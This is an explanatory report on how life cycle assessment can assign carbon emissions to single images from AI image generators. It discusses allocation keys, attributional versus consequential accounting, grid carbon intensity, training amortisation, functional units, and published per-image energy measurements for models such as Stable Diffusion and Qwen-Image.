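# Attributing the carbon emissions of image-generating AI models to single images

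## What a life cycle assessment counts and where an image model's emissions arise

Life cycle assessment (LCA) is a method that adds up the environmental effects of a product from raw materials to disposal. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes its principles as ISO 14040 and the detailed requirements as ISO 14044. ISO last reviewed ISO 14040 (ISO, 2006) in 2022 and kept it in force. The term "product" covers services as well as goods, so the method also applies to a website that generates images on request. Other industries have long used LCA, but its use for digital services is recent, and there are no agreed rules yet for applying it to image-generating AI.

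An LCA has four phases. The practitioner first sets the goal and scope, deciding what the result is for, who will read it, and which processes count. The second phase, inventory analysis, is mostly collecting data on what goes into and comes out of each process, such as kilowatt-hours of electricity and kilograms of gas. Impact assessment then converts those flows into a few common measures. For instance, methane and carbon dioxide warm the climate by different amounts per kilogram, so both are converted to carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e). In the last phase, interpretation, the practitioner works out which conclusions the results support and how much they would change under other assumptions. People rarely complete the phases in order, because gaps in the data often force them to revise the scope.

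A carbon footprint is an LCA that measures only the effect on the climate. Kim, Yoo and Chung (2025), in *Toward Sustainable Generative AI*, a review of how researchers measure AI's emissions, name ISO 14067 and the GHG Protocol as the usual standards; the Protocol's Product Standard covers single products. Measuring only the climate effect is quicker, but it leaves out other environmental effects. *Understanding the Environmental Impact of Generative AI Services*, an LCA of the image generator Stable Diffusion, attributes 45% of the service's carbon footprint to users' devices and the networks connecting them to the data centre. Those two sources also account for more than 85% of the service's depletion of metals and minerals, which a carbon footprint doesn't measure.

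ISO 14040, reproduced unchanged in the Bahamas Bureau of Standards & Quality's *DBNS ISO 14040:2006* (2023), prescribes no single way of conducting an LCA. Under the standard, decisions within an LCA should rest on natural science first, then on other sciences or international conventions, and on value choices only where none of these will do. A carbon figure for one image relies on all of these grounds. For example, it includes the electricity a processor uses, which can be measured, and a share of the emissions from the cement in a data centre's walls, which depends on a choice of how many years to spread them over that is much closer to a convention.

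### Four terms and a cloth mill

The results of an LCA relate to a functional unit, the defined amount of service that the product delivers. The example in the Bahamas Bureau of Standards & Quality edition is hand-drying, where paper towels and hot-air dryers can be compared per pair of hands dried.

Suppose a mill weaves cloth for shirts and tablecloths, and we want to assess the shirts. The functional unit might be one shirt that lasts a hundred washes. The system boundary is the list of processes whose emissions count. Here it would include cotton growing, weaving and sewing, perhaps washing, but probably not the lights in the shop.

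The mill makes two products, so its emissions have to be divided between them. Practitioners call this allocation, and the quantity they use to set each product's share is the allocation key. Say the mill emits 12 tonnes of CO2e in a month and weaves cloth for 10,000 shirts and 10,000 tablecloths. If the key is the number of pieces, each shirt gets 0.6 kg. If the key is weight, each shirt gets 0.4 kg, because a tablecloth takes twice as much cloth. If the key is income, and the finer shirt cloth brings in two thirds of the mill's income, each shirt gets 0.8 kg. The looms ran the same way in all three cases, so the results differ only because of the key. Weight is arguably the key that best reflects what causes the emissions, since looms use more electricity the more they weave, and ISO 14044 ranks physical keys above economic ones.

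Emissions from making the looms are also hard to assign to single pieces of cloth. Suppose they came to 40 tonnes, all emitted before the mill produced any cloth. Amortisation spreads a one-off emission like this over the outputs or years it serves. Over a million pieces, it comes to 40 g each. If the mill closes after half a million, the correct figure is 80 g, and the 40 g assigned to each piece sold was too low.

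All of this is attributional assessment, which assigns each product a share of existing emissions. A consequential assessment instead estimates how a decision, such as making one more shirt, changes total emissions.

### How an image model makes a picture

Diffusion models are the most widespread kind of image generator, according to *The carbon impact of AI video generation* (2026), a report by the climate consultancy Carbon Trust. Training is the computation that sets a model's parameters before anyone uses it, and it requires a large collection of captioned pictures. The training program adds a random amount of noise (coloured speckle) to a picture and feeds the noisy picture and its caption to the model, which estimates the noise. The program compares the estimate with the noise it added and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It does this for a batch of pictures at a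 time, over hundreds of thousands of batches.

Inference, running the trained model to produce an output, starts from pure noise and uses the user's prompt in place of the caption. The model estimates the noise, and the program removes part of it and feeds the slightly cleaner picture back into the model. Each pass is called a denoising step, and a picture typically takes a few dozen. Every step runs the whole network, so the electricity used for a picture rises roughly in proportion to the number of steps. It also rises with resolution. With the same model and settings, the subject of the picture doesn't affect the energy used.

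Many current image generators are part of larger multimodal models, which handle both text and pictures. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation built into GPT‑4o, the company's general model at the time. OpenAI (2025) classed it as autoregressive, meaning that it predicts each piece of a picture from the pieces before it, much as a chatbot produces words. OpenAI's successors to that system lead the field in late 2026. GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst held the first two places for art in Arena's public vote (2026) on 29 November, ahead of models from Microsoft, xAI, ByteDance and Google. Versions of GPT Image 2.5 also topped Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* that autumn.

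The change matters for carbon accounting because a general model's training serves text as well as images, and because producing an image may now involve more than generating it. eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation* (2026) describes a mode in which the model searches the web and plans a layout before generating the image.

### Where the emissions arise

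Emissions from the electricity that equipment uses while it runs are operational emissions. Those from making, transporting and disposing of equipment and buildings are embodied emissions. An image service has both, at these points:

| Source | What causes the emissions | When they arise |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Collecting, filtering and captioning pictures | Once per model |
| Experiments | Trial runs, failed runs, the search for good settings | Once per model |
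| Training | The computation that sets the parameters | Once per model, and again at each retraining |
| Hardware manufacture | Making chips, servers and buildings | Once per machine or building |
| Inference | Running the model on a prompt | With every image |
| Cooling and power supply | Removing heat, converting current | Alongside all computing, so partly with every image |
| Network | Carrying the prompt and the picture | Mostly all the time, whatever the traffic |
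| User device | Making and running a phone or computer | Manufacture once, electricity with every image |

The early stages are the worst documented. *Understanding the Environmental Impact of Generative AI Services* excludes the production of training data, describing the process as too opaque to analyse. Kim and colleagues note that a figure for training can vary greatly depending on whether it covers failed runs, data processing and the search for settings, or only the successful run.

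The energy used in the successful run can be estimated reasonably well. *Understanding the Environmental Impact of Generative AI Services* repeated a small part of Stable Diffusion's training on a single server with a power meter attached. Energy use rose linearly with the number of training steps, so the paper scaled the measurement to the full length of the training and an assumed 32 servers. This gave 33,900 kWh for the phase that produced version 1.5. For an earlier version, an estimate from the processors' rated maximum power, the usual shortcut, was 6% higher than the metered one, while software readings were about a fifth lower than those from the external meter. These errors are tolerable for this subject. Among large text models, Carbon Trust found training emissions ranging from about 50 to about 10,000 tonnes of CO2e, though the underlying studies differ in what they count.

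Hardware manufacture is usually worth counting, but the data centre building often isn't. Carbon Trust used a figure of 7,000 kg of CO2e per square metre for a data centre's structure and its electrical and cooling plant. Spread over 60 years, this is 117 kg a year. In Virginia, generating the electricity for the computing equipment on that square metre emits nearly 23,000 kg a year, so the building adds about half a percent. In a sparsely filled data centre on France's low-carbon grid, the building adds 8% because the emissions from electricity are much lower.

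Some operational emissions occur even when no picture is being generated. In a Google study of text generation cited by Carbon Trust, idle machines accounted for 10% of the operational energy, and cooling and other overhead for 8%. A fixed network line draws nearly the same power whether or not it is carrying a picture. *Understanding the Environmental Impact of Generative AI Services* acknowledges this but still attributes a share of that power to the service. Carbon Trust excludes networks and user devices from its assessment of AI video, partly because generating a video takes far more energy than delivering it. That reason is weaker for still pictures. Stable Diffusion's footprint came to 463 tonnes for a year and 150 million pictures, or about 3.1 g per picture, and excluding devices and networks would reduce that to 1.7 g.

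### From electricity to grams

*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) gives the carbon total for a whole AI system as embodied emissions, plus training once, plus inference summed over the system's life. Divided among images, and with devices and networks left aside, that becomes:

emissions per image = (electricity per image × carbon intensity) + share of embodied emissions + (training emissions ÷ number of images)

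Carbon intensity is the CO2e released per kilowatt-hour of electricity, and it varies by grid and hour. The electricity used is the computing equipment's power draw multiplied by its running time and by power usage effectiveness (PUE), which accounts for cooling and other overhead. A PUE of 1.2 means that overhead adds 20% to the electricity the computing equipment uses.

Suppose that equipment drawing 1,000 watts makes an image in three seconds, at a PUE of 1.2. That is 1 watt-hour. At the American average that Carbon Trust uses, 410 g per kilowatt-hour, the image causes 0.41 g of operational emissions. Suppose also that making the equipment emitted 400 kg and that it works without a break for four years, about 126 million seconds. Three of those seconds carry 0.01 g. (If it stands idle half the time, 0.02 g.)

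The training estimate can use the measured 33,900 kWh. At the same PUE and carbon intensity, that amounts to 16.7 tonnes of emissions, or 0.11 g for each of the year's 150 million images. This brings the total to 0.53 g per image, about a fifth of it from training.

The training share of 0.11 g per picture depends on how many pictures people request. It would have been 1.1 g with 15 million pictures, more than everything else combined, and 0.01 g with 1.5 billion. The 0.41 g from the energy for making each picture stays the same, at least in this simple calculation. On these numbers, the total energy for making pictures overtakes the energy for training after about 41 million of them. Carbon Trust puts an AI video clip of about five seconds at 50 to 100 g, and most of that range comes from differences in the assumed size of the training emissions and how they are allocated.

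Dividing a model's training emissions among its images requires the number of images it will make in its whole life. Nobody knows that number when the model is released, and outsiders may not know it later either. The estimate of 150 million images for Stable Diffusion is based on 75 million visits and assumes that half of them led to one request, which returned four images. If only a quarter of the visits led to a request, each image's share of the training emissions doubles.

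Demand can also change quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), published on 8 September, reported that the company's image tools were producing more than 3 billion images a week. Eight weeks later, OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) gave a figure of 4 billion. At that rate, the tools would match a year of Stable Diffusion's output in about six hours. These counts combine several models, and new versions come out often. Version 2.0 was released in April 2026, 2.5 in September and 2.6 in November. A developer who wants to publish a per-image figure on the day of release has to guess how popular the model will be and how many months will pass before the next one replaces it.

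## Deciding what question a per-image figure should answer

The worked example above came to 0.53 g of CO2e per image, including 0.11 g from training. Deciding not to make one of those images would save roughly 0.41 g, the emissions from electricity, because the training is finished and the server already exists. Both figures can be right for different questions, since the attributional result (0.53 g) is the image's share of total emissions and the consequential result (0.41 g) is the amount avoided by not making it.

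For a popular model the two results are close, but they differ nearly fourfold when the training emissions are divided among a tenth as many images. *Consequential and attributional approaches to LCA*, a guide from the consultancy Ecometrica for biofuel reporting, warns that people who don't separate the two questions can end up using the wrong method. This is an easy mistake to make with images, for example when an assessor calculates one image's share of the emissions and someone else tells users they will save that much by generating one image fewer.

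An attributional assessment also assigns the image a few seconds' worth of the emissions from making the user's phone, whereas a consequential one assigns none unless image tools lead people to replace their phones sooner.

The consequential answer also depends on the size of the decision. Servers that are already running can generate a single image, but a company that commits to a hundred million images a year may cause its provider to order more servers. The emissions from manufacturing those servers would then count.

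### Average and marginal electricity

The same distinction applies to the grid. Average carbon intensity covers all of a grid's power plants, while marginal intensity covers only those whose output changes with demand.

Suppose a grid gets half its electricity from dams, which emit almost nothing, and half from gas plants, which emit 400 g of CO2 per kilowatt-hour. The average intensity is about 200 g. If demand rises slightly one evening, the dams have no water to spare and the gas plants supply the extra, so the short-run marginal intensity is 400 g. If demand rises permanently, the utility may build wind farms with some gas as backup, and the long-run marginal intensity might be 100 g. An image that takes one watt-hour is therefore assigned 0.2 g, 0.4 g or 0.1 g, depending on which intensity is used.

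Most academic studies use average emission rates, according to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper on how companies should count emissions from the AI services they buy. These rates are the easiest to get, and they fit the GHG Protocol's rules. The white paper suggests that long-run marginal rates may suit AI better in theory, since data centres are now large enough to influence which power plants are built. But few people use those rates and experts dispute how to calculate them, so the framework makes them optional.

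Using a marginal grid intensity doesn't by itself make an assessment consequential. *Attributional & consequential life cycle assessment*, a paper on how to define the two approaches, allows average or marginal data in either. An assessor could use a marginal intensity and still divide the training emissions among all images, but the result wouldn't clearly answer either question.

### Past training and future training

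The answers to the two questions differ most over training. In *Estimating the Environmental Impact of Generative-AI Services Using an LCA-Based Methodology*, another assessment of Stable Diffusion, Berthelot, Jay and colleagues treat training as a fixed impact of launching the service. They count all of it when they assess the service over its life, and a share of it when they assess a single use. For the consequential question, a finished training run counts for nothing, because generating one more or one fewer image doesn't change its emissions.

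However, developers train new models partly because they expect people to use them. Let T be the emissions from training a developer's future models, and N the number of images the developer expects to sell. The attributional share of each image is T/N. The consequential share is the extra training that one more image brings about, dT/dN. If training emissions rise by ε percent when expected demand rises by 1 percent, then

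dT/dN = ε × T/N

If the developer trains in strict proportion to demand, ε is 1 and the two shares are equal. If it trains for other reasons, such as a rival's new release, ε is 0 and the image causes no training. If ε is 0.5 and future training is on the same scale as the past run, the 0.11 g in the example becomes about 0.055 g.

One image can influence the decision to start a new training run. Suppose the developer approves a new run for every additional billion images. Any one image then has about a one in a billion chance of causing an entire run. Almost every image changes nothing, but the expected effect of each is a billionth of a run, the same as its average share.

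There is little evidence on the size of ε. OpenAI released several image models in quick succession as usage grew, but either demand or competition could explain that. Estimating ε requires knowing what OpenAI would have trained with fewer users, which even its own staff may not know. For a model that handles both text and images, ε for images could be low even when the training run is enormous, because the developer might have trained the model anyway for text alone.

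### The dispute over attributional results

LCA practitioners have argued about the two approaches since at least 2000, and biofuels are the best-known test case. An attributional assessment of maize ethanol adds up the emissions from growing the maize and from distilling and burning the ethanol. Even if the total is 40% below that of petrol, a government that replaces petrol with ethanol may not cut emissions by 40%. The new demand could raise crop prices and lead farmers elsewhere to clear forest to plant more, and the policy could then increase emissions. The assessment misses the emissions from this clearing because the forest isn't in the ethanol's supply chain.

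Plevin, Delucchi and Creutzig (2013) argued in *Using Attributional Life Cycle Assessment to Estimate Climate Change Mitigation Benefits* that attributional results mislead policymakers. They wrote that practitioners often present these results as if a policy based on them will deliver the calculated benefit.

The journal printed three letters in response. Dale and Kim (2014), in *Can the Predictions of Consequential Life Cycle Assessment Be Tested*, raised what is probably the hardest question for advocates of consequential assessment. Once a policy is in force, nobody can observe the world without it, whereas an assessor can at least check an attributional figure against meters and production records. Another objection is that it's unfair to compare consequential assessment in theory with attributional assessment in practice, since real consequential studies rely on economic models with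 doubtful assumptions of their own. Plevin, Delucchi and Creutzig (2014), in *Response to Comments*, answered that much of the letters' criticism fell outside the scope of their article.

A more modest defence of attributional results is that they help to identify possible improvements. *Coupling attributional and consequential LCA* cites Tillman, who argued this in 2000 and also pointed out how hard it is to work out which systems a decision will change. A breakdown of an image's footprint is well suited to finding improvements. A developer can use it to decide whether to work on the model's efficiency or on keeping servers busy, without predicting what users would do if the service didn't exist.

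*Attributional or consequential Life Cycle Assessment* (Weidema, Pizzol and colleagues, 2018) links the modelling choices to different ideas of social responsibility. A later rebuttal, *Social responsibility is always consequential*, argues that responsible decision-makers must always answer for the consequences of their decisions, and may also accept responsibility for other activities in the supply chain. This is persuasive for someone deciding whether to generate ten thousand pictures, but less so for a company reporting last year's emissions, where there is no decision to assess and readers want to know how much of a known total belongs to each party.

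Plevin and colleagues' criticism applies to images, since a share of past emissions is a poor estimate of what a user could save. Dale and Kim's criticism also applies, because nobody can test a consequential figure that depends on ε.

Weidema and colleagues also observed that published studies rarely state and justify their modelling choices. Berthelot and colleagues state theirs in one sentence but give no reason for it. The reason was presumably practical, because they had measured the electricity use and had estimates of visitor numbers, but could not tell from either what those visitors would otherwise have done.

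They list the effects that a consequential study would bring out. A shift from ordinary digital services to AI-based ones could greatly increase the footprint of the whole computing sector, more so if productivity gains lead people to consume more (a rebound effect). Data centres would grow and fill with graphics processors, which have a greater environmental impact than ordinary processors and are harder to share between tasks, so more of them would stand idle. These effects concern future totals, so even an accurate share for each of today's images would not reveal them.

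### A marginal estimate that leaves out training

In *What's the environmental impact of my AI usage?* (2026), the data scientist Hadley Wickham considers this question for text generation, after spending nearly $6,000 on AI coding tools in about six months. Wickham wanted to estimate the effect of one additional token (a word or part of one), and so left out training and the manufacture of the processors. Wickham calculated that running the open model Kimi K3 on an eight-processor server takes 0.14 kWh per million tokens, which emits about 50 g of CO2 at the American average of 348 g per kWh. Scaled up by spending to cover the other models, a year's use came to about 780 kg, compared with 25,400 kg from a year of flights.

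The estimate is only partly marginal. It uses an average grid intensity and includes electricity that the server would have drawn anyway, since Wickham assumes that idle processors draw 30% of full power. On the same assumptions, processing an additional million tokens on a server already switched on adds only about 0.064 kWh, or 22 g of CO2. The calculation also counts the penalty for running below capacity twice, implying that the server draws more power at 75% load than at full load. Correcting this alone would lower the estimate from 0.14 kWh to about 0.10 kWh. These problems make the figure too high as a marginal estimate, so they don't undermine the comparison with flying.

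It is mostly right to leave out training when the figure is for a user deciding whether to send another request, because no choice the user makes can undo a finished training run. Leaving it out also avoids having to guess how many images the model will generate in its lifetime. *Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment* (Fernandez, Na and colleagues, 2026) shows for a text model that the training share becomes small with enough use.

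The evidence cited for the view that counting inference may be enough for the largest models is weaker than it first looks. Meta has put inference at 70% of the power it uses for AI, and Google at 60%, which leaves 30% to 40% for everything else. Fernandez and colleagues reply that a modern model has to serve billions of requests before inference overtakes training. In their example, the figure per request remained very sensitive to the model's lifespan until the model had served at least tens of billions of requests.

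Accounting practice also favours including training. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* compares a trained model to a factory or a machine, because the developer invests once and the asset produces output for as long as it is in service. LCA counts such capital goods unless they prove negligible, and in the white paper's example of a company using a leading text model, training makes up 32% to 56% of the footprint. If every user leaves training out because its emissions have already occurred, about a third or more of the emissions are attributed to no one.

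Aggregation is a problem even without training. Innes (2026), in *Should we worry about the environmental impact of our own use*, accepts that a single text prompt has a negligible effect but points out that billions a day have a significant one. Aggregation matters more with future training, because Wickham's $6,000 is revenue and a developer seeking money for its next training run will point to customers like this one. ε is therefore unlikely to be zero.

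Gilbert (2025), writing for the Bennett School in Cambridge, would rather see AI companies disclose the climate impact of developing their models than have the public worry about individual use. This suggests a reasonable compromise, in which a per-image figure can leave out past training if it is labelled as marginal and the training emissions appear in somebody's accounts, most naturally the developer's. If nobody accounts for those emissions, leaving them out only makes the total look smaller.

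### Five tests of a fair figure

People who call a carbon figure unfair may mean that it omits something, that it attributes emissions to the wrong party, or that another assessor would have got a different number. The following five tests distinguish these complaints.

| Test | A figure passes if |
|---|---|
| Adding up | The shares of all images, and of anything else the same equipment and models produce, sum to the actual emissions |
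| No double counting | No emission appears in more than one share |
| Cause | The share follows what causes the emission, wherever it is possible to find a cause |
| Agreement | Independent assessors with the same records reach similar figures |
| Incentive | Someone who chooses the option with the lower figure doesn't increase total emissions |

The first two overlap, but a sum can be correct by accident if an omission offsets a double count. A figure can also pass both and still be misleading. Suppose a provider buys clean electricity for a tenth of its operations and assigns all of it to its image generator. The provider's total is correct, and it has counted each kilowatt-hour once. But the image generator appears almost free of emissions although the provider has bought no additional clean power, and customers who switch to it for that reason don't reduce emissions. *Estimating GHG Emissions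 from AI Use* prevents this by requiring providers to divide clean electricity among their workloads in proportion to consumption.

The tests can also conflict. Suppose training two image models emitted 10 tonnes of CO2e each. Model A emits 0.5 g per image in use and makes 5 million images in its lifetime. Model B emits 1 g and makes 100 million. Dividing the training emissions equally among each model's images adds 2 g to each of A's and 0.1 g to each of B's, so the published figures are 2.5 g and 1.1 g. These figures pass the test of adding up, and they count nothing twice. But they fail the test of incentive, because a customer who compares them chooses B, and every image then emits 0.5 g more than it would have with A.

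Leaving training out of the figure solves the problem for the customer but makes the figure a misleading measure of the developer's progress. Suppose a new version of a model saves 0.1 g per image, and training it emits 10,000 tonnes, the top of the range that Carbon Trust found for large text models. The savings would equal the training emissions only after 100 billion images, or 25 weeks at OpenAI's rate of 4 billion a week. OpenAI replaced version 2.5 after eight weeks. A figure without training would still show an improvement with each release, so a developer judged on it could increase its total emissions while its score improved.

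So no single number is likely to pass all five tests. *Attributional and Consequential Life Cycle Assessment*, a book chapter that proposes criteria for LCA methods, similarly concludes that criteria such as feasibility and accuracy conflict, so they can structure a discussion of the methods but can't objectively identify the best one. Which test to relax depends on how the figure will be used. The figures in a company's annual report have to add up, while advice to users should above all get the incentive right.

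### Uncertainty and arbitrariness

Here, uncertainty means the part of a disagreement between two assessors that better data would reduce. Arbitrariness means the part that would remain even if both had complete records, because they made different choices that no data could settle.

The cloth mill's records were complete, so nothing was uncertain, but a shirt's share still depended on the allocation key. The number of images that Stable Diffusion produced, by contrast, is uncertain, because it has a true value that the operator's logs would supply.

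Published ranges often mix uncertainty about the facts with choices about method. In the white paper's example, a company spends $100,000 a year on AI. An estimate from spending alone gives 13.4 tonnes of CO2e, and one from data supplied by the provider gives 3.2 to 4.5 tonnes. Most of that gap is uncertainty that disclosure would remove. The range of 32% to 56% for training is also uncertainty, since it depends on the model's lifetime output. But knowing that output wouldn't settle whether to divide training emissions by tokens, requests or revenue, and that choice could change the figure again.

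Innes calls an average footprint per prompt "at best arbitrary, and at worst misleading". Most of the reasons Innes gives concern which model ran, on which grid, and whether the user asked for text or video, but a provider could record all of these for each prompt.

Fixing the question removes some of the arbitrariness. Until the assessor does so, an image's share of past training emissions could be anything from zero upwards. If the question is how much one fewer image would save, that share is zero. The factor ε is harder to classify. There is presumably a fact about how much training would follow from more demand, so ε is uncertain rather than arbitrary, but even complete records of what the developer did wouldn't show what it would have done with fewer customers.

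An assessor should report uncertainty as a range, which should narrow as developers disclose more. Where figures differ because the choice of attribution rule is arbitrary, the assessor should give a separate figure for each rule and name the rule, since a range would misleadingly suggest that a true value lies somewhere inside it.

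## Choosing the unit: one image of what kind

Anyone reporting emissions in grams per image has to specify the kind of image as well as the attribution rule. The functional unit should describe the service precisely enough that two assessors would measure the same thing. "One image" is too vague because it could mean a thumbnail or a poster, and it could mean the image a user kept or one they discarded.

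Emissions could plausibly be counted per generated image at fixed settings, per request (which may return several images), per image the user accepts, or per year of running the service. The generated image is the easiest unit to measure in a laboratory, so most published energy figures use it.

### How much the settings matter

Iyengar, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Scaling Laws for Diffusion Models*, measured four open image models on Nvidia graphics processors under many combinations of settings. They started by counting arithmetic operations. Besides the denoising steps, a diffusion model reads the prompt once and converts the result into pixels once, so

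operations per image = reading the prompt + (steps × operations per step) + conversion to pixels

Even with only ten steps, the middle term makes up more than 90% of the total. Many models also use classifier-free guidance, which makes a picture follow its prompt more closely. The model then estimates the noise twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, which doubles the operations. Energy use was almost proportional to the number of operations. For the three larger models, doubling the operations multiplied the energy by 1.96 to 1.99, other things being equal.

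One of these was Qwen-Image, a model with 20 billion parameters. It used 0.051 Wh on an A100 processor to generate a 256×256-pixel image in ten steps without guidance. A 1024×1024-pixel image in 50 steps with guidance took 3.58 Wh, or 70 times as much. The larger size multiplied the energy by about seven, the extra steps by about five and guidance by about two. Generating these images emits 0.02 g and 1.5 g of CO2e at the American average of 410 g per kilowatt-hour.

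Energy figures are easily quoted with the wrong settings. The study's range runs from 0.051 Wh for a 256×256-pixel image to 3.58 Wh for a 1024×1024 one. *AI Image Generators*, a news article by Ruf, one of the study's co-authors, mistakenly gives the lower figure for 512×512. An image of that size took 0.12 Wh at the lowest settings and 1.12 Wh at the highest. Going from 512×512 to 1024×1024 at the highest settings therefore roughly triples the energy if nothing else changes.

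Energy use per image also depends on numerical precision, the number of bits the processor uses for each number. At 1024×1024 pixels, with 50 steps and guidance, Flux.1 used 4.3 Wh per image with 16-bit numbers and 34 Wh with 32-bit numbers. If an assessor stated only the image size and number of steps, the energy could still differ by a factor of about eight.

The choice of model affects the energy used per image about as much as the settings do. Bertazzini, Albisani and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of an Image*, made 9,180 measurements of 17 open models on a workstation with an RTX 4090 graphics processor. Median energy per image ranged from 0.086 Wh for LCM-SSD-1B, which needs few steps, to 4.08 Wh for Lumina. Prompt length made no significant difference.

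Their results on size were less regular. Going from 512×512 to 1024×1024 pixels multiplied the energy by 3.85 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and by 4.75 for Lumina, but left it unchanged for the PixArt models. The PixArt result would make sense if the software generated every square picture at the same size and then resized it, though the study doesn't test this. If so, the size of the file a user receives doesn't reliably indicate how much computation produced it.

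A smaller measurement comes from Paludan, Fredsgård and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Sustainable Creativity Support*, a study of how designers use image generators. It can be set beside the others, with 16-bit numbers throughout for the Iyengar rows:

| Source | What the model generated | Equipment covered | Wh per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iyengar and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 2, 512×512, 50 steps, guidance | One A100, excluding idle power | 0.10 |
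| Iyengar and colleagues | Qwen-Image, 512×512, 50 steps, guidance | One A100, excluding idle power | 1.12 |
| Iyengar and colleagues | Qwen-Image, 1024×1024, 50 steps, guidance | One A100, excluding idle power | 3.58 |
| Bertazzini and colleagues | 17 models, three sizes, default steps | RTX 4090, main processor and memory | 0.09 to 4.08 (medians) |
| Paludan and colleagues | A Stable Diffusion 1.5 variant, 512×512, 30 steps | A local computer | About 0.3 |

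These figures all exclude data centre cooling and vary in how much of the computer they cover, so small differences between rows mean little.

Newer measurements cover more recent hardware. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025), which used A100 and H100 processors, reports that diffusion models generally need about as much energy per request as larger text models such as Mistral Large (123 billion parameters). *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026), from the same project, adds the B200 processor and tests image models including Flux.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5. It found that text models use less energy per token when a server handles more requests at once. Image generators probably gain less from this, because generating a single image already uses most of a processor's arithmetic units. Still, anyone publishing a figure should state how many images the processor was generating at once, which was one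 in the measurements by Iyengar and colleagues.

Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell published an average of 2.9 Wh per image in 2024, and Carbon Trust continued to use it for still pictures in June 2026. With an allowance for cooling and other equipment, this came to about 1.5 g per image. Paludan and colleagues attribute the tenfold gap between that average and their own result to larger models, higher resolutions and more steps. The 2.9 Wh figure isn't implausible for a large picture today, but it is now mainly of historical interest because it averages several older models and settings.

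All these measurements come from open models that researchers can run themselves. Bertazzini and colleagues left out DALL·E and Midjourney because they couldn't test them. Iyengar and colleagues suggest that their method could estimate the energy use of closed models, but companies would have to disclose the size of the network and the number of steps. The method also wouldn't apply to autoregressive generators such as the one in GPT‑4o.

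### Why emissions per megapixel don't work

A single emissions figure per megapixel would remove the need to state the image size. Carbon Trust tried this for video with the megapixel-frame (a million pixels in one frame) but rejected it as a functional unit.

The report's own energy estimates show why. An eight-second clip at 24 frames per second takes 381 Wh at 720p (1280×720 pixels) and 1,847 Wh at 1080p (1920×1080). That is 2.2 Wh per megapixel-frame for the smaller clip and 4.6 Wh for the larger one. A video model compares each patch of the clip with every other patch, including those in other frames, and this part of the work grows with the square of the number of patches. A user who relied on the 720p figure to estimate a 1080p clip would get less than half the right answer. (The estimates extrapolate from one study of one fairly small video model, so the exact ratio may differ elsewhere.)

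Carbon Trust instead chose a five-second video at 720p, with 30 frames per second and 50 denoising steps, as its unit. It recommends that providers publish separate figures for 1080p and 2160p. It kept the megapixel-frame only as a fallback for dividing electricity use among videos when operators know the year's total but can't measure each video.

For still images, a per-megapixel figure fails in the opposite direction, because small images use more energy per megapixel than large ones. In Iyengar and colleagues' measurements of Qwen-Image, with 50 steps and guidance, the energy per megapixel falls from 7.4 Wh at 256×256 pixels to 4.3 Wh at 512×512, then levels off at 3.3 to 3.4 Wh at the two larger sizes. For Flux.1, it falls from 11.3 Wh at the smallest size to 4.1 Wh at the largest.

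The design of Flux.1 explains most of this. The model processes 512 pieces of text alongside the patches of the picture, whatever the picture's size. A 256×256 picture has 256 patches, for a total of 768 pieces, while a 1024×1024 picture has 4,096, for a total of 4,608. The larger picture has 16 times as many pixels but only six times as many pieces, and generating it used 5.8 times the energy.

Image providers would do better to follow Carbon Trust's choice and publish figures for a few common sizes. Between 768 and 1024 pixels a side, energy per megapixel is steady enough for rough conversions between sizes, but that may not hold for much larger images.

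There is less reason to copy the fixed number of steps. A functional unit should describe what the user gets, which is a picture, however many steps it took. Some models can make a picture in two steps, and a unit that required 50 would hide the improvement that saves the most energy. Bertazzini and colleagues left each model at its default number of steps because a model designed for two steps gives worse pictures at 50. Autoregressive models don't have denoising steps. The number of steps belongs in the description of the measurement, along with the hardware and the precision.

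If the unit doesn't specify the number of steps, it must specify quality, or a provider could lower its figure by making worse pictures. Bertazzini and colleagues measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a set of generated pictures with those of real photographs, with lower scores being better. Higher energy use is not evidence of a better picture, since Flash SD3, a modified version of Stable Diffusion 3, had the best score while using little energy, and Lumina had the worst score while using the most.

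However, FID applies to a collection of pictures and doesn't test whether any of them matches its prompt. The score also depends on the size requested. Lumina scored badly largely because of its 512×512 pictures, which were smaller than the 1024×1024 and above its developers had tuned it for. A minimum score on a named test, at the size in the functional unit, would be a reasonable safeguard, but it wouldn't guarantee that users found the pictures equally useful.

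### Stable Diffusion per picture, per request and per year

The assessment of Stable Diffusion by Berthelot and colleagues shows how the choice of unit changes the result. They ran the model on a server with eight A100 processors, similar to those its developers had used, and measured its electricity use with an external power meter. They took the number of visits to the public website from web-traffic services. The assessment covered users' devices, networks, web hosting, inference and training.

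The study used two functional units, following a recommendation of the International Telecommunication Union. The first takes the user's view and covers one person visiting the site and submitting one prompt, which returns four images by default. The second takes the host's view and covers one year of service, during which the site ran version 1.4 of the model for two months and version 1.5 for ten.

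One use caused 7.84 g of CO2e, and a year of service caused 360 tonnes. The year also used 2.48 GWh of primary energy, and it depleted metals and minerals by as much as making 5,659 smartphones. (The 360 tonnes include training for versions 1.4 and 1.5 but not for the versions they grew out of, which would add noticeably to the total.)

The figures of 463 tonnes and 150 million pictures a year come from the group's later article, *Understanding the Environmental Impact of Generative AI Services*. At four pictures of 512×512 pixels per request, that makes 37.5 million requests, from 75 million visits. Simple division gives the other units:

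| Unit | 2024 paper | Later article |
|---|---|---|
| A year of service | 360 tonnes | 463 tonnes |
| A visit | Not given | 6.2 g |
| A request returning four pictures | 7.84 g | 12.3 g |
| A generated picture | 1.96 g | 3.1 g |
| An accepted picture, if users keep one of the four | 7.84 g | 12.3 g |

The 360 tonnes can't be converted directly into grams per picture, because the 2024 paper doesn't give the number of pictures for the year. Dividing 360 tonnes by 7.84 g gives an estimate of about 46 million uses. That is more than the 37.5 million requests in the later article, so the number of requests can't explain why the later total is higher. The later article also counts more sources of emissions, including data storage and the training of every version.

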